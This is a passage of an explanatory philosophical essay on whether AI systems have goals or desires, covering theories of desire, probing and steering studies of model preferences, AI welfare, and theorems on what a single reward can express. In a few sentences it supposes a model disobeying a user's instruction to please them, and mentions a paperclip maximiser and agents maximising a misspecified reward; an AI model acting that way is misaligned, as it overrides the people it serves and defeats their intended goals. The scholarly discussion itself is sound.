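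The two sides also often mean different things by "agent". For Sutton and Barto, the agent is whatever learns and decides, so it includes the rule that updates the network. While that rule is running, the system with two levers eventually follows the reward after the payouts swap. One can reasonably describe this larger system as working to increase its reward, though not very efficiently. Turner's claims are about the network that the rule produces, which may have a different target or none.

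But reward, like an examiner's marking scheme, is a standard applied from outside, and knowing it isn't enough to predict what the network will do once training ends. If the payouts then swap, "maximise reward" still describes a problem, but the network fails at it on nearly every pull. An observer has to know the two scores that training left behind to predict that the network will keep pulling left.

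## The view that a real goal requires desire

A car's satnav meets all three conditions for having a goal as an inner state. It stores a destination, it recommends turnings because it predicts that they lead there, and a new address redirects it, even to a place it has never been. Yet most people would say that the goal is the driver's. A driver who gives up halfway and goes home may be disappointed, but nothing has gone wrong for the satnav.

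A person can picture a flooded kitchen in detail, and know exactly how to flood it, without having a flooded kitchen as a goal, because they have no wish to flood it. Cases like this are the best reason to think that a real goal requires desire. Belief alone isn't enough either. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, points out that people who believe they are in mortal danger have no motive to do anything about it unless they also want to stay alive. On this view, a satnav has a goal only in the sense that a letter has a destination, because the desire belongs to a person.

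A defender of inner goals can reply that the satnav's address selects actions, unlike the picture of the flood, and that borrowed words sometimes become literal, as "memory" has for computers. Anyone who still insists that a goal requires desire has to explain what wanting adds to a stored outcome that selects actions. Philosophers have given several answers, and under some of them the satnav would count as wanting something.

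### Four theories of desire

Someone who wants tea will usually make some, enjoy the thought of it and judge it a good idea. *Desire* (Schroeder, 2006) surveys attempts to work out which such effects are part of desire itself and which only tend to accompany it. The answer makes a big difference for machines, and two cases are useful to compare. One is a chess program that learned by playing against itself and now chooses moves by searching ahead and rating positions with a learned value function. The other is a chat model that has finished both stages of its training and answers questions with its weights frozen.

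According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that a desire is a disposition to act. Pettit's *Desire* (1998) describes one such account, which defines desire by its role in combining with belief to produce action, not by any feeling. The simplest version of the theory is too broad, since a person with a stutter is disposed to stutter but doesn't want to. On the usual version, to desire an outcome is therefore to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. This still has counterexamples. A nervous tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will cause a double fault may serve that way because of that belief, without wanting to double fault.

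The chess program passes this test if its predictions can count as beliefs. It picks moves it predicts will lead to a win, and if its opponent blocks one attack, it looks for another. But it can pursue a win only by moving pieces, so its wanting amounts to much less than a human player's. The chat model is harder to judge. To pass, it would have to pursue some outcome by varied means, but a small change in the wording of a prompt can make it behave very differently.

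On Schroeder's own theory, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. He bases this on neuroscience, arguing that the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system is the common cause of the actions and pleasures we associate with desire, and that its output is a learning signal. The theory fits reinforcement learning well, but it has a strange result. While the chess program trains, part of the training system recognises checkmate and turns it into a reward that changes the network, so the whole system arguably wants to win. Once engineers remove the training code, nothing drives learning, so the finished program no longer wants to win, even though it plays exactly as well.

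The chat model loses its desires in the same way. During post-training, a reward model represented what raters like and drove the updates, so the training system arguably wanted high ratings. The frozen model wants nothing, unless learning within a conversation counts as reward-based. The theory also implies that a creature that could never move or feel could still have desires. Its defenders have to say that investigation can overturn our everyday idea of desire, as it has with other natural kinds.

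On a third theory, to desire something is to represent it as good. Some philosophers take this representation to be a belief, while Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie take it to be more like a perception, in which the thing appears good. Suppose the chess program's value function rates a position at 0.6. This number could just represent a win as likely, as a weather forecast represents rain as likely. But the program also uses the number to choose its moves, which goes beyond forecasting. Whether that counts as representing the position as good depends on how much such a representation requires. If it requires a concept of goodness, then rats probably don't want to get away from cats, which is hard to believe.

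### A direction for "good"

Experiments on language models provide evidence about this theory. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for an evaluative representation, one that encodes how favourable something is to the model in its current context. For example, representing an ice cream as good is evaluative, while representing it as cold is descriptive.

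Researchers gave two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, many pairs of tasks and had them choose which task in each pair to do. They calculated a score for each task from these choices. They then trained a probe, a weighted sum of the numbers inside the network as it reads a task, to predict the scores. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the actual scores at about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

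A probe might succeed just by recognising topics, so the researchers also tested whether its ratings changed with the model's preferences. In Gemma, the probe normally rated harmless tasks above harmful ones, by 4.52 points on average. When a prompt told the model to play an evil character, the probe rated the harmful tasks higher, by 1.15 points. The ratings of a similar probe on a separate network that only encodes the content of text didn't reverse.

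Finally, they changed the numbers inside Gemma along the direction the probe had found. When they pushed one task down and the other up, Gemma chose the first task about 1% of the time. When they reversed the pushes, it chose that task about 99% of the time. Pushing in a random direction had no effect.

This is strong evidence that something in Gemma plays the role of "seeming good". If the third theory requires only that, Gemma has a desire. But it is hard to say whose desire it is, since one line of text can reverse it. Gilg and colleagues considered whether the direction merely tracks obedience to the character description, but they could also use it to make the model choose tasks that went against that description.

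On the fourth theory, to desire that something be the case is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case and displeasure when it seems not to be. Galen Strawson defends this theory by imagining creatures that can't act at all but would be pleased by some things and displeased by others. Such creatures do seem to have desires. One objection is that pleasure seems to be an effect of getting what one wants, so it can't be the wanting itself. If this theory is right, there is no good reason to credit either machine with desires. Winning games isn't evidence of pleasure, and a chat model's "I'd love to help" isn't good evidence either, because the model learned from text by many people who wrote the same thing.

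Other theories treat desire as a combination of such features, and a system must have enough of them to count as having a desire. The chess program would then be a borderline case, because it acts and evaluates but shows no sign of feeling.

### Is a chat model stable enough to want anything?

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They argue that nearly every theory of these states requires some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act, and they find good evidence for the representations. One example is Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers could tell from its internal numbers whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Every game of Othello starts with one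 of four moves. When the researchers left one of these openings out of the training data, the network played those games just as well as the others.

But a model can represent a board without wanting anything. To test for desires, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. Suppose a model plays the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. If the model wants money, its offer should change when it learns that the other player accepts anything above $1, but not when the prompt says "share" instead of "divide". Goldstein and Levinstein are therefore looking for behaviour that changes with the model's information about how to reach the goal, but not with the wording alone.

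The published results on such games are suggestive at best. ChatGPT-3 tended to make higher offers in this game after playing the other role, while ChatGPT-4's offers didn't change. Goldstein and Levinstein think results like these suggest that models can use game theory with other agents. But the earlier text could also have simply influenced the later offers, which is the kind of instability the test is supposed to rule out.

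Coding agents are better evidence. They break a large objective into smaller ones, write code across several files, run tests and try again when a plan fails. These are the sort of varied means that count as evidence under the action-based theory. Goldstein and Levinstein mention three complications: users set these agents' goals, each session starts without memory of the last, and alignment training may produce shallow habits that depend on the prompt instead of a coherent set of desires. The first two are not very damaging, because an employee can want to finish a job that somebody else assigned, and a person with amnesia can still want to eat. The third is more serious, because an agent whose behaviour is a collection of separate habits may not be trying to achieve any one thing.

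Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have desires, and they suggest two replies. One is that each conversation creates a separate agent. On this view, an agent playing chess on Tuesday would want to win and have no interest in the poem that Monday's agent was writing. Gilg and colleagues' results fit this reply fairly well, since the model's evaluations depend on which character it is playing. The reply still requires stability within a conversation, and it implies a very large number of short-lived agents.

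The other reply is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that its inconsistent answers show a gap between what it believes and what it says. Gilg and colleagues looked for a preference shared by all of a model's characters and found no clear sign of one. But a model that plays an evil character on request may be doing so to please the user, so this result isn't decisive. If the goal of pleasing the user is compatible with every answer, though, it explains no more than the lectern's desire to stay put. To explain more, it would have to predict something surprising, such as a model disobeying an instruction because the user would be happier with the result.

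Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open, and recommend testing how well the strategies of models in games survive changes to the prompt.

### Many beliefs and one desire

Frankish gives language models the benefit of the doubt by adopting Dennett's theory, on which a system has beliefs if attributing them to it successfully predicts its behaviour. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac was married, and it correctly answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It also said that the bride was in Berdychiv that day, and that a fan who wanted to visit the town where Balzac married should go there. Frankish thinks nobody could have predicted these answers without crediting the model with a belief about where the wedding took place. By this standard, language models have millions of beliefs.

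Attributing desires to the model is harder to justify. Treating it as a speaker who wants to inform and help people predicts its answers well, but Dennett's method assigns a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs, and Frankish can't find any need that talking to people would meet. People want to communicate because they are living, social creatures who depend on cooperation. A language model doesn't have to sustain itself or reproduce, and it gains nothing by warning someone about a fire, so there seems to be no basis for attributing these desires to it.

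Frankish attributes a single desire to chatbots, the desire to play what he calls the chat game. The aim is to produce replies that are cooperative by the standards of human conversation, meaning informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Similarly, the simplest motive to give a chess computer is a desire to play chess, since it doesn't play for enjoyment or to pass the time. On this account, a chatbot that writes "I'm sorry" is making a move in a game and not apologising. Frankish calls such systems "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning they have plenty of beliefs but hardly any desires.

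If a chess computer with no needs can want to play chess, though, a lack of needs can't rule out a desire to help people. Frankish's remaining argument is simplicity: one desire predicts everything that a longer list would. That was more convincing for the chatbots he discussed than it is for coding agents. He says we should attribute a richer set of desires to people because their talk is connected to everything else they do. An agent that edits files and reruns tests until they pass also does more than talk. We could extend the game to include repairing software, but then "it wants to play the game" would predict no more than "it wants the tests to pass" does.

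### Which bat?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions. They conclude that language models' outputs are meaningless because the models can't have these intentions.

Their main example is a woman called Sita, who says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it is an animal, but it is a piece of sports equipment, and everyone listening assumes she means the equipment. Most people would still judge that she said something false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret it differently. Such an intention doesn't have to be conscious, as long as Sita's concept of the animal explains her use of the word.

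Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons to deny that language models have even this much. Models break text into tokens, which are common strings of characters and needn't be units of meaning. The string "bat" gets the same list of numbers whether it means the animal or the club. The same kind of network can process protein sequences or brain scans, so nothing in it marks its data as language. And since training only teaches a model to predict tokens, any implicit intention it has would be to predict the next one, so if they are right, a chat model can't want to tell anyone anything.

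The point about "bat" is accurate only at the start of the process. Each layer of the network then updates the numbers for a word using the words before it, as Goldstein and Levinstein explain, so "bat" can have different numbers after "the cave was home to a" and after "the cricketer picked up a". Othello-GPT was also trained only to predict tokens, yet it developed a representation of the board. Both facts weaken the argument that models couldn't have intentions, though neither proves that they do.

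Another reply is that specific intentions aren't necessary. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Lucy, who first hears of the mathematician Peano when she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, she is wrong, but she is still talking about Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him. Language models also get their words from people. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a name takes an intention to use it as others do, which is missing in Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. This seems right, but the intention may be very slight, and Mandelkern and Linzen say they know of no clear argument that models can't have it.

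Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have to explain why the outputs seem meaningful and teach people things. They compare the outputs to a trail that an ant accidentally leaves in the sand in the shape of an English sentence. A reader can't help interpreting the trail, and in effect pretends that a competent speaker wrote it. They call the result "ersatz meaning". The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an ant's trail wouldn't answer a follow-up question.

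Whether a system's words mean anything is a separate question from whether it desires anything. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that someone who reads French sentences aloud without knowing French still has beliefs and desires, whether or not we count the spoken sentences as meaningful. A chess program's moves have no linguistic meaning, but they can still be attempts to win. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that models lack intentions is the part of their argument that matters for goals, and it needs better support than the way models encode words.

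### Can a program be harmed?

Much of the interest in this question is moral. According to one important theory of welfare, a life goes well to the extent that it satisfies the desires of whoever is living it. If a disposition to act is enough for desire, and desire is enough for welfare, the world contains a lot more welfare than people thought. A chess program that played a million decisive games against itself would satisfy a million desires to win and frustrate another million. A thermostat connected to a broken boiler would be worse off because its desire for a warmer room would be frustrated.

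We could accept this and give such systems very little moral weight. In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, Tomasik (2014) argues that even the reinforcement learning agents of that time had very small but nonzero ethical importance, but the argument relies on the possibility of sentience, not just on goals. More plausibly, a concept of goals designed to predict or score machines is too thin to support conclusions about harm. Goldstein and Levinstein say that a system may need something besides desires, such as consciousness, before it can be harmed.

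If welfare requires feeling, knowing that a system has a goal doesn't tell us whether it has welfare. *The talker feeler gap* gives the example of a paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI whose only aim is to make paperclips. It could be excellent at this without feeling any pleasure or pain. If it did have feelings but they made no difference to its decisions, we couldn't tell from its behaviour whether a given request felt good or bad.

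Berg argues in *Why Learning Requires Feeling* that the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience is itself an error in predicting progress towards a goal. Learning needs a signal that is positive when things go better than expected and negative when they go worse. In Berg's view, that positive or negative sign is the same thing as how the experience feels.

Identifying feeling with prediction error works better than identifying it with reward, for a mathematical reason. Suppose a task never ends, the discount factor is 0.9, and the best policy earns −1 at every step while another earns −2. Their returns are −10 and −20. If an engineer adds 3 to every reward, the policies earn 2 and 1 per step, and their returns become 20 and 10. The same policy is still best and the agent needn't behave any differently, so it would be surprising if the engineer had turned misery into joy. The prediction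 errors don't have this problem. Once the agent has learned what to expect from the best policy, its temporal-difference error is the same before and after the change:

Before: −1 + 0.9 × (−10) − (−10) = 0

After: 2 + 0.9 × 20 − 20 = 0

But if feeling were this prediction error, an agent that always received a reward of −1 and had learned to expect it would feel nothing. People with chronic pain still feel it even when they expect it. Berg's argument shows at most that learning needs a signal that can be positive or negative, which even the five-square learner has.

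Biological evidence also counts against simply equating pleasure with a reward signal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Desire* cites evidence that rats without a working reward system can still enjoy tastes, and that some pleasure-causing drugs act independently of that system. In *The Pursuit of Value*, De Font-Reaulx calls it empirically implausible that felt pleasure is the brain's version of a reward signal.

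In the 2026 talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin asks what a conscious state would have to do to be a good or bad feeling. It would have to pick out something, such as an action or a stimulus, and motivate the system to repeat, pursue or avoid it. Butlin also suggests, more tentatively, that it would have to feed into further thinking instead of causing an action directly.

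Under these conditions, training a system on reward wouldn't guarantee that it had feelings. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, as with the two levers, reward changes the weights only after the network has processed its input, so it can't have made the network feel good or bad about that input at the time. Freezing a system's weights wouldn't guarantee that it had no feelings, either. AlphaGo's value network is a better candidate for having them, because its ratings still guide AlphaGo's moves after training, when there are no rewards.

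Butlin also rejects the idea that only living things could have the necessary interests. Animals have good and bad feelings connected with reproduction, which doesn't keep them alive, and a machine could in principle copy the internal processes behind those feelings. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who wants to apply Frankish's point about needs not just to desires but also to feelings.

In language models, reward does seem to connect with something like good and bad. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, trained models to move through a maze made of emoji with no obvious emotional associations. They rewarded the models for reaching a ruler and penalized them for reaching a card index. They found that the directions inside the network corresponding to rewarded and punished choices were nearly opposite.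 Pushing a model along the punished direction made it describe itself more negatively, express more uncertainty, refuse more requests and keep going back over its own reasoning.

Swapping the emoji didn't change the results, so the pictures weren't responsible. The maze training didn't create the direction either, because pushing a model that had never seen the maze along it had the same effects. Han explains in a summary, *How's it going?*, that the direction also tracked whether a model's answers to mathematics questions were correct. The researchers call it a "functional welfare axis", meaning that it makes the model behave as if things were going well or badly for its goals, but they don't claim that the model experiences anything. That caution is justified, because the effects largely persisted when they replaced reinforcement learning with imitation, and a model could have learned from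 human writing how people sound when things go badly.

Some researchers think it is worth preparing for the possibility that AI systems have feelings before anyone can confirm it. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) recommends precautions that AI companies can take now. Thomas (2025), in *Qualia Optimization*, assumes that AI systems might someday feel pleasure or pain, and sets out mathematical problems in which a designer considers the quality of those experiences as well as performance. To apply this to a real system, the designer would need to know which of the system's internal numbers, if any, corresponded to pleasure. If the designer chose the wrong one, training could raise that number without making the system feel better.

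## Whether one reward number can express every goal

Defining an agent's goal as its reward avoids the question of whether the agent has desires. Sutton's reward hypothesis implies that every goal can be expressed as a reward, and the definition works in general only if that is true. Since 2021, researchers have proved several theorems about when a reward can express a given goal.

### Alice, Bob and the two rooms

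Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind for a learning agent, Bob. Alice can communicate the task only through a reward function, which gives a number for what happens at each step. Bob tries to maximise the return. They ask whether Alice can always find a reward function that matches the task.

If the task is to follow one policy, Alice can reward every action that agrees with it. But she may instead accept several policies and reject the rest, or rank policies from best to worst. In a grid with a goal and a fire, "reach the goal quickly" identifies the best policy but doesn't specify whether standing still is better than walking into the fire. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that the whole ranking matters in practice. Training rarely finds the best policy in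 complicated environments, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly.

Abel and colleagues consider only "Markov" rewards, the usual kind in reinforcement learning. These depend on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, but not on anything earlier. They prove that no Markov reward can express certain tasks.

Their best example has two states, which we can think of as rooms. Each room has a left door and a right door, and both lead to the other room. Alice wants Bob to use a different door in each room but doesn't mind which he uses where. So "left then right" and "right then left" are acceptable, and the other two policies are not.

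Let a and b be the rewards for going left and right in the first room, and c and d the rewards for going left and right in the second. If Bob goes through each room once, the returns are:

- Left then right: a + γd
- Right then left: b + γc
- Left then left: a + γc
- Right then right: b + γd

The first two returns add up to a + b + γc + γd, and so do the last two. Suppose both acceptable policies are optimal, with a return of M each. The returns of the two unacceptable policies must then also add up to 2M. Since M is the highest possible return, neither can exceed it, so both equal M. All four policies are therefore optimal, and no reward makes only the two that Alice wants optimal. Going back and forth forever multiplies all four returns by 1/(1 − γ²), so the argument still holds.

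Letting one acceptable policy earn more than the other doesn't help if both must still earn more than the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable pair's returns would then have to add up to more than the unacceptable pair's, but the two sums are always equal.

A Markov reward for the second door can't depend on which door Bob chose first. If a sign in the second room showed his first choice, the sign would be part of the current state, and Alice could reward Bob for choosing the other door. So the example shows a limit of rewards that can't depend on earlier choices, not a limit of using a single number.

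Another of their examples is less worrying. Alice prefers one policy to another, but the two differ only in a state that Bob never reaches, so they produce the same events and no reward can rank one above the other. We might similarly prefer a friend who would never steal over one who has never had the chance, but that preference is more about character than about a task.

To see how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. For each set, an algorithm either found a suitable reward or established that there wasn't one. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. Real tasks aren't random sets of policies, so we can't infer from this how often engineers would have the problem. But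 at least one easily described task fails: "always move in the same direction" on a grid, whichever direction that is.

Some tasks also have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Alice may therefore need to know where Bob will be working before choosing a reward.

### Five conditions on a preference

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) ask what conditions a goal must meet for a reward to express it. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles on histories. They include gambles because an agent can rarely be sure what will happen. They prefer this to treating a goal as a set of acceptable policies, because an agent given a policy would only have to carry it out, which would take little intelligence.

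Four of their conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work on rational choice in the 1940s:

1. Completeness: of any two gambles, either one is better or they are equally good.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate.
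4. Continuity: if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference meets these conditions if and only if we can give every outcome a number, its utility, so that the preferred gamble is always the one with the higher expected utility. This gives us a reward of sorts for each step, which is the amount by which the step changes the utility of the history so far. But that amount may depend on everything that has happened, so calculating it could require remembering all of it.

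Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, "temporal γ-indifference", to remove the dependence on the past. Take any two futures, A and B, and put the same experience, t, before both. The strength of the preference between them must then change by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. They express this as indifference between two gambles:

- a 1/(1 + γ) chance of t followed by A, and otherwise B
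- a 1/(1 + γ) chance of t followed by B, and otherwise A

Suppose t is an hour's wait, A is a concert and B is a film. If γ is 1, each gamble is a coin toss. One offers the concert after a wait or the film immediately, and the other offers the film after a wait or the concert immediately. A person who meets the condition with γ = 1 doesn't mind which event is delayed. An impatient person who prefers concerts would rather wait for the film. With γ = 0.9, the chance of a wait rises to about 53%, which is just enough to make this person indifferent.

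Their theorem is that a preference meets all five conditions if and only if there are a Markov reward r and a discount γ for which

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

and the better gamble is always the one with the higher expected u. Here h is any history, and the empty history has a utility of 0. The reward is unique except for its scale, so doubling every reward leaves the preference the same. The discount can differ from one experience to another, and a discount of 0 means that nothing afterwards matters, as at the end of a game. There is also a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check it.

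The task with two rooms breaks the fifth condition. If Bob goes left first, Alice prefers that he go right next, and vice versa. Bob's first choice of door therefore reverses Alice's preference, but multiplying by a factor between 0 and 1 can only weaken a preference or remove it.

### Reasonable goals that break the conditions

Suppose a delivery company wants its van to deliver as many parcels as possible, provided that its expected emissions are no more than 5 units a day. The van has three possible plans:

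| Plan | Parcels | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Slow route | 60 | 5 |
| Fast route | 100 | 8 |
| Stay in the garage | 0 | 0 |

The company prefers the slow route because the fast one exceeds the limit. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the van goes out at all. The slow route now averages 30 parcels and 2.5 units, while the fast route averages 50 parcels and 4 units. Both routes are within the limit, so the company prefers the fast one. This breaks independence, because adding the same alternative to both options reversed the preference. Bowling and colleagues use a more abstract example to show that goals with such constraints can also break continuity.

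The company's best plan is to take the fast route on a randomly chosen five-eighths of days and stay in the garage on the rest. This averages 62.5 parcels and exactly 5 units. No single reward could make this plan better than both of the plans it mixes, because its expected return is a weighted average of theirs.

A defender of the reward hypothesis could reply that the company should care about actual emissions over the year, not an average over coin tosses. Such a preference can satisfy independence. But whether the van can take the fast route in December then depends on how much it has emitted since January, so a Markov reward works only if the state includes that running total.

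*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) points out that "safety first" breaks continuity. Suppose a delivery robot's owner prefers a fast delivery to a slow one, but won't accept any extra risk of injuring someone to get it. Continuity requires some chance of injury at which the fast delivery is as good as the slow one. No such chance exists for this owner, because the fast delivery is better if it is safe and worse if it carries any risk.

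A huge penalty doesn't solve this. If a fast delivery earns 10, a slow one earns 9 and an injury subtracts 1,000,000, the robot will accept a risk of injury of just under one in a million to arrive sooner. A larger penalty lowers the acceptable risk but never makes it zero.

Shakerinava and colleagues show that two numbers are enough for such a goal. The first measures safety. The second measures everything else and matters only when two options are equally safe. They acknowledge that goals with no trade-offs may be uncommon in practice. A robot that strictly put safety first would probably never leave the depot, because every trip carries some risk. Most people who say "safety first" accept small risks, so continuity may describe their goals better than a strict priority on safety.

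Caution about money or points causes a different problem. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a reliable 5 points to a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble yields 5.5 on average. One standard model of caution values the final total at its square root. For someone with no points, the sure 5 is worth √5 ≈ 2.24 and the gamble is worth half of √11, about 1.66. But someone who already has 100 points should take the gamble, because it is worth about 10.27 and the sure 5 would be worth about 10.25. These preferences satisfy the first four conditions but break the fifth, because the better choice depends on how many points the person already has. Silver and colleagues claimed in *Reward is enough* that a single reward can represent risk-averse goals. That is true in this case, but only if the state includes the score so far.

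Skalse and Abate also discuss goals about what an agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". A designer who knows the building can penalise the robot for entering any room it can't get back from. The same instruction would require penalising different rooms in a different building.

### When rewards simply add up

In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) find the condition that produces a plain sum of rewards, the form used in the reward hypothesis. They begin with a weaker condition, memorylessness, which requires that the past never changes which of two futures is better. Together with von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, memorylessness gives each event two numbers, a reward and a positive multiplier for everything that comes afterwards.

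For example, suppose someone can spend the summer on a beach holiday worth 2 or a language course worth 1, and then take a short trip abroad worth 1 or a long one worth 2. The holiday doesn't change the value of the later trip, but the course multiplies it by five. The long trip is better whichever summer they chose, so this preference is memoryless. Choosing the better summer and the better trip separately gives the holiday and the long trip, worth 2 + 2 = 4. The course and the long trip are worth 1 + 5 × 2 = 11.

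Expressing utility as a plain sum of rewards requires a stronger condition, additivity. If two gambles each have a branch with the same beginning, replacing that beginning with another in both gambles must not change which one is preferred, even if their other branches differ. We can then choose the best version of each part of a history without considering the other parts, which does not hold for the language student. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that additivity and the four earlier conditions hold if and only if the utility of a history is the sum of its rewards. Bowling and colleagues show that additivity is the special case of their fifth condition in which γ is always 1.

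An engineer could still use a plain sum here by including "speaks the language" in the state and giving trips a larger reward when it is true. The reward hypothesis is easiest to defend when the state includes the whole history, because the first four conditions are then enough for some reward to exist. But a learner that treats every history as a new state never sees the same state twice, so it has great difficulty learning from experience.

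### One reward or several?

Vamplew and colleagues think that agents should receive several rewards instead of one. Silver and colleagues had argued that one reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives, but weighting has a known weakness. Suppose a kitchen robot can spend the evening cooking, cleaning, or doing some of each:

| Plan | Food | Cleanliness |
|---|---|---|
| Only cook | 10 | 0 |
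| Only clean | 0 | 10 |
| Some of each | 4 | 4 |

Suppose a family rates three plans for the evening on food and cleanliness. The first plan scores 10 for food and 0 for cleanliness, the second scores 0 and 10, and the third scores 4 on both. If the family judges each plan by its lower score, it prefers the third. But if it adds the scores with weight w on food and 1 − w on cleanliness, the totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two totals is always at least 5, so no weights give the third plan the highest total.

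This shows only that a weighted sum is the wrong number. The family could instead use the lower of the evening's two scores as the reward, which would be 0, 0 and 4. That no longer works if they judge the whole month by the lower of its two totals, because tonight's best plan then depends on whether cooking or cleaning has fallen behind. Skalse and Abate consider rules that rank policies by their expected totals on several rewards. They prove that if any single Markov reward reproduces such a ranking, a weighted sum of the original rewards does too. They conclude that a single reward can't express most of these rules.

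Vamplew and colleagues also cite animals' separate drives, such as hunger and thirst. A brain region that seems to compare different goods gives food a higher value when the animal is hungry. This is weak evidence against a single reward, because one reward that depended on the animal's hunger could have the same effect.

Vamplew and colleagues have a better argument, which is that priorities change. A robot that has learned to predict food and cleanliness separately can adjust as soon as the family starts to care more about cleanliness, while one trained only on a combined score must learn again. Separate predictions also make it easier to explain a decision and to detect an unfamiliar conflict. They imagine a parrot getting loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. A system that tracks the objectives separately could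 detect that it lacks information about which trade-off people want, and request it.

Silver and colleagues reply that maximising one reward is the general problem, and that a method for solving it also solves special cases, while a method for a special case doesn't usually generalise. Vamplew and colleagues answer that having one reward is itself a special case of having several. Both arguments are compatible with the reward hypothesis. An agent with many drives still has to choose one action, and if its preferences meet the five conditions, a single reward describes them. Several rewards may still be easier to specify, learn from and correct.

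Combining different people's preferences into one reward is harder. *LEMUR* (2026), which presents a method for learning several rewards from human feedback, warns that a single reward can mix up distinct criteria. A single reward can also fail when raters disagree. Suppose one rater ranks three chatbot answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each rater's are transitive, so giving each answer one number cannot reproduce them.

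A standard reward model can't represent raters' preferences when two-thirds prefer answer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. To predict the first two majorities, it must score A about 0.69 higher than B, and B about 0.69 higher than C. A then scores about 1.39 higher than C, so the model predicts that 80% of raters prefer A to C, when only a third do. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, which loses the pattern of disagreement.

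There are many alternatives to a single Markov reward. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways to specify an objective, including logical formulas with words like "always" and "eventually". They suspect the most expressive ones are generally too hard to optimise. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) argues for replacing reward with goals and constraints, partly because maximising reward makes an agent's plans harder to interpret.

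### Values that cannot be compared

Completeness, the first condition, requires that any two options be ranked, even if only as equally good. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues question this condition. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that some values, perhaps including justice and mercy, can't be ranked against each other.

Suppose someone can't decide between becoming a judge and becoming a musician. If they considered the two careers equally good, a slightly higher salary for judges should settle the choice. Often it wouldn't, which suggests that they don't consider the careers equal and have no ranking of them.

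The person eventually has to choose, and so does a robot, but choosing doesn't require ranking the options. The person may become a judge without thinking it the better career, and might just as reasonably have chosen music. If an engineer writes a single reward that covers both careers, it will contain an exchange rate between them, even if nobody thinks that rate is right. Several rewards with no rule for combining them would leave the careers unranked, but something else would then have to determine what the agent does.

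Abel and colleagues recommend that researchers be aware of what the five conditions exclude, but don't conclude that they should abandon reward. They add that preferences are only one way to describe goals.

### Whose preferences?

All these theorems concern whether a reward can match a given preference or task. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to sentences and preferences to what the sentences mean. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank policies in the same order. The 2021 paper about Alice and Bob similarly suggests treating reward as a way to express a task, not as a definition of what a task is.

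The theorems show only that a reward can adequately express a preference somebody has already specified, so they don't support defining a goal as a reward.

The preference can belong to the agent, which Bowling and colleagues call a "subjective goal", or to the designer, which they call an "objective goal". With an objective goal, the designer sends the agent a reward and may see things that the agent can't. The theorem applies in both cases, so Alice can want a clean kitchen and express this in a reward without Bob wanting anything.

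The reward may not match the designer's preferences either, as with the office-cleaning robot. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models those preferences as a true reward that the agent doesn't know. The agent instead maximises an approximation, which may not match anyone's preferences.

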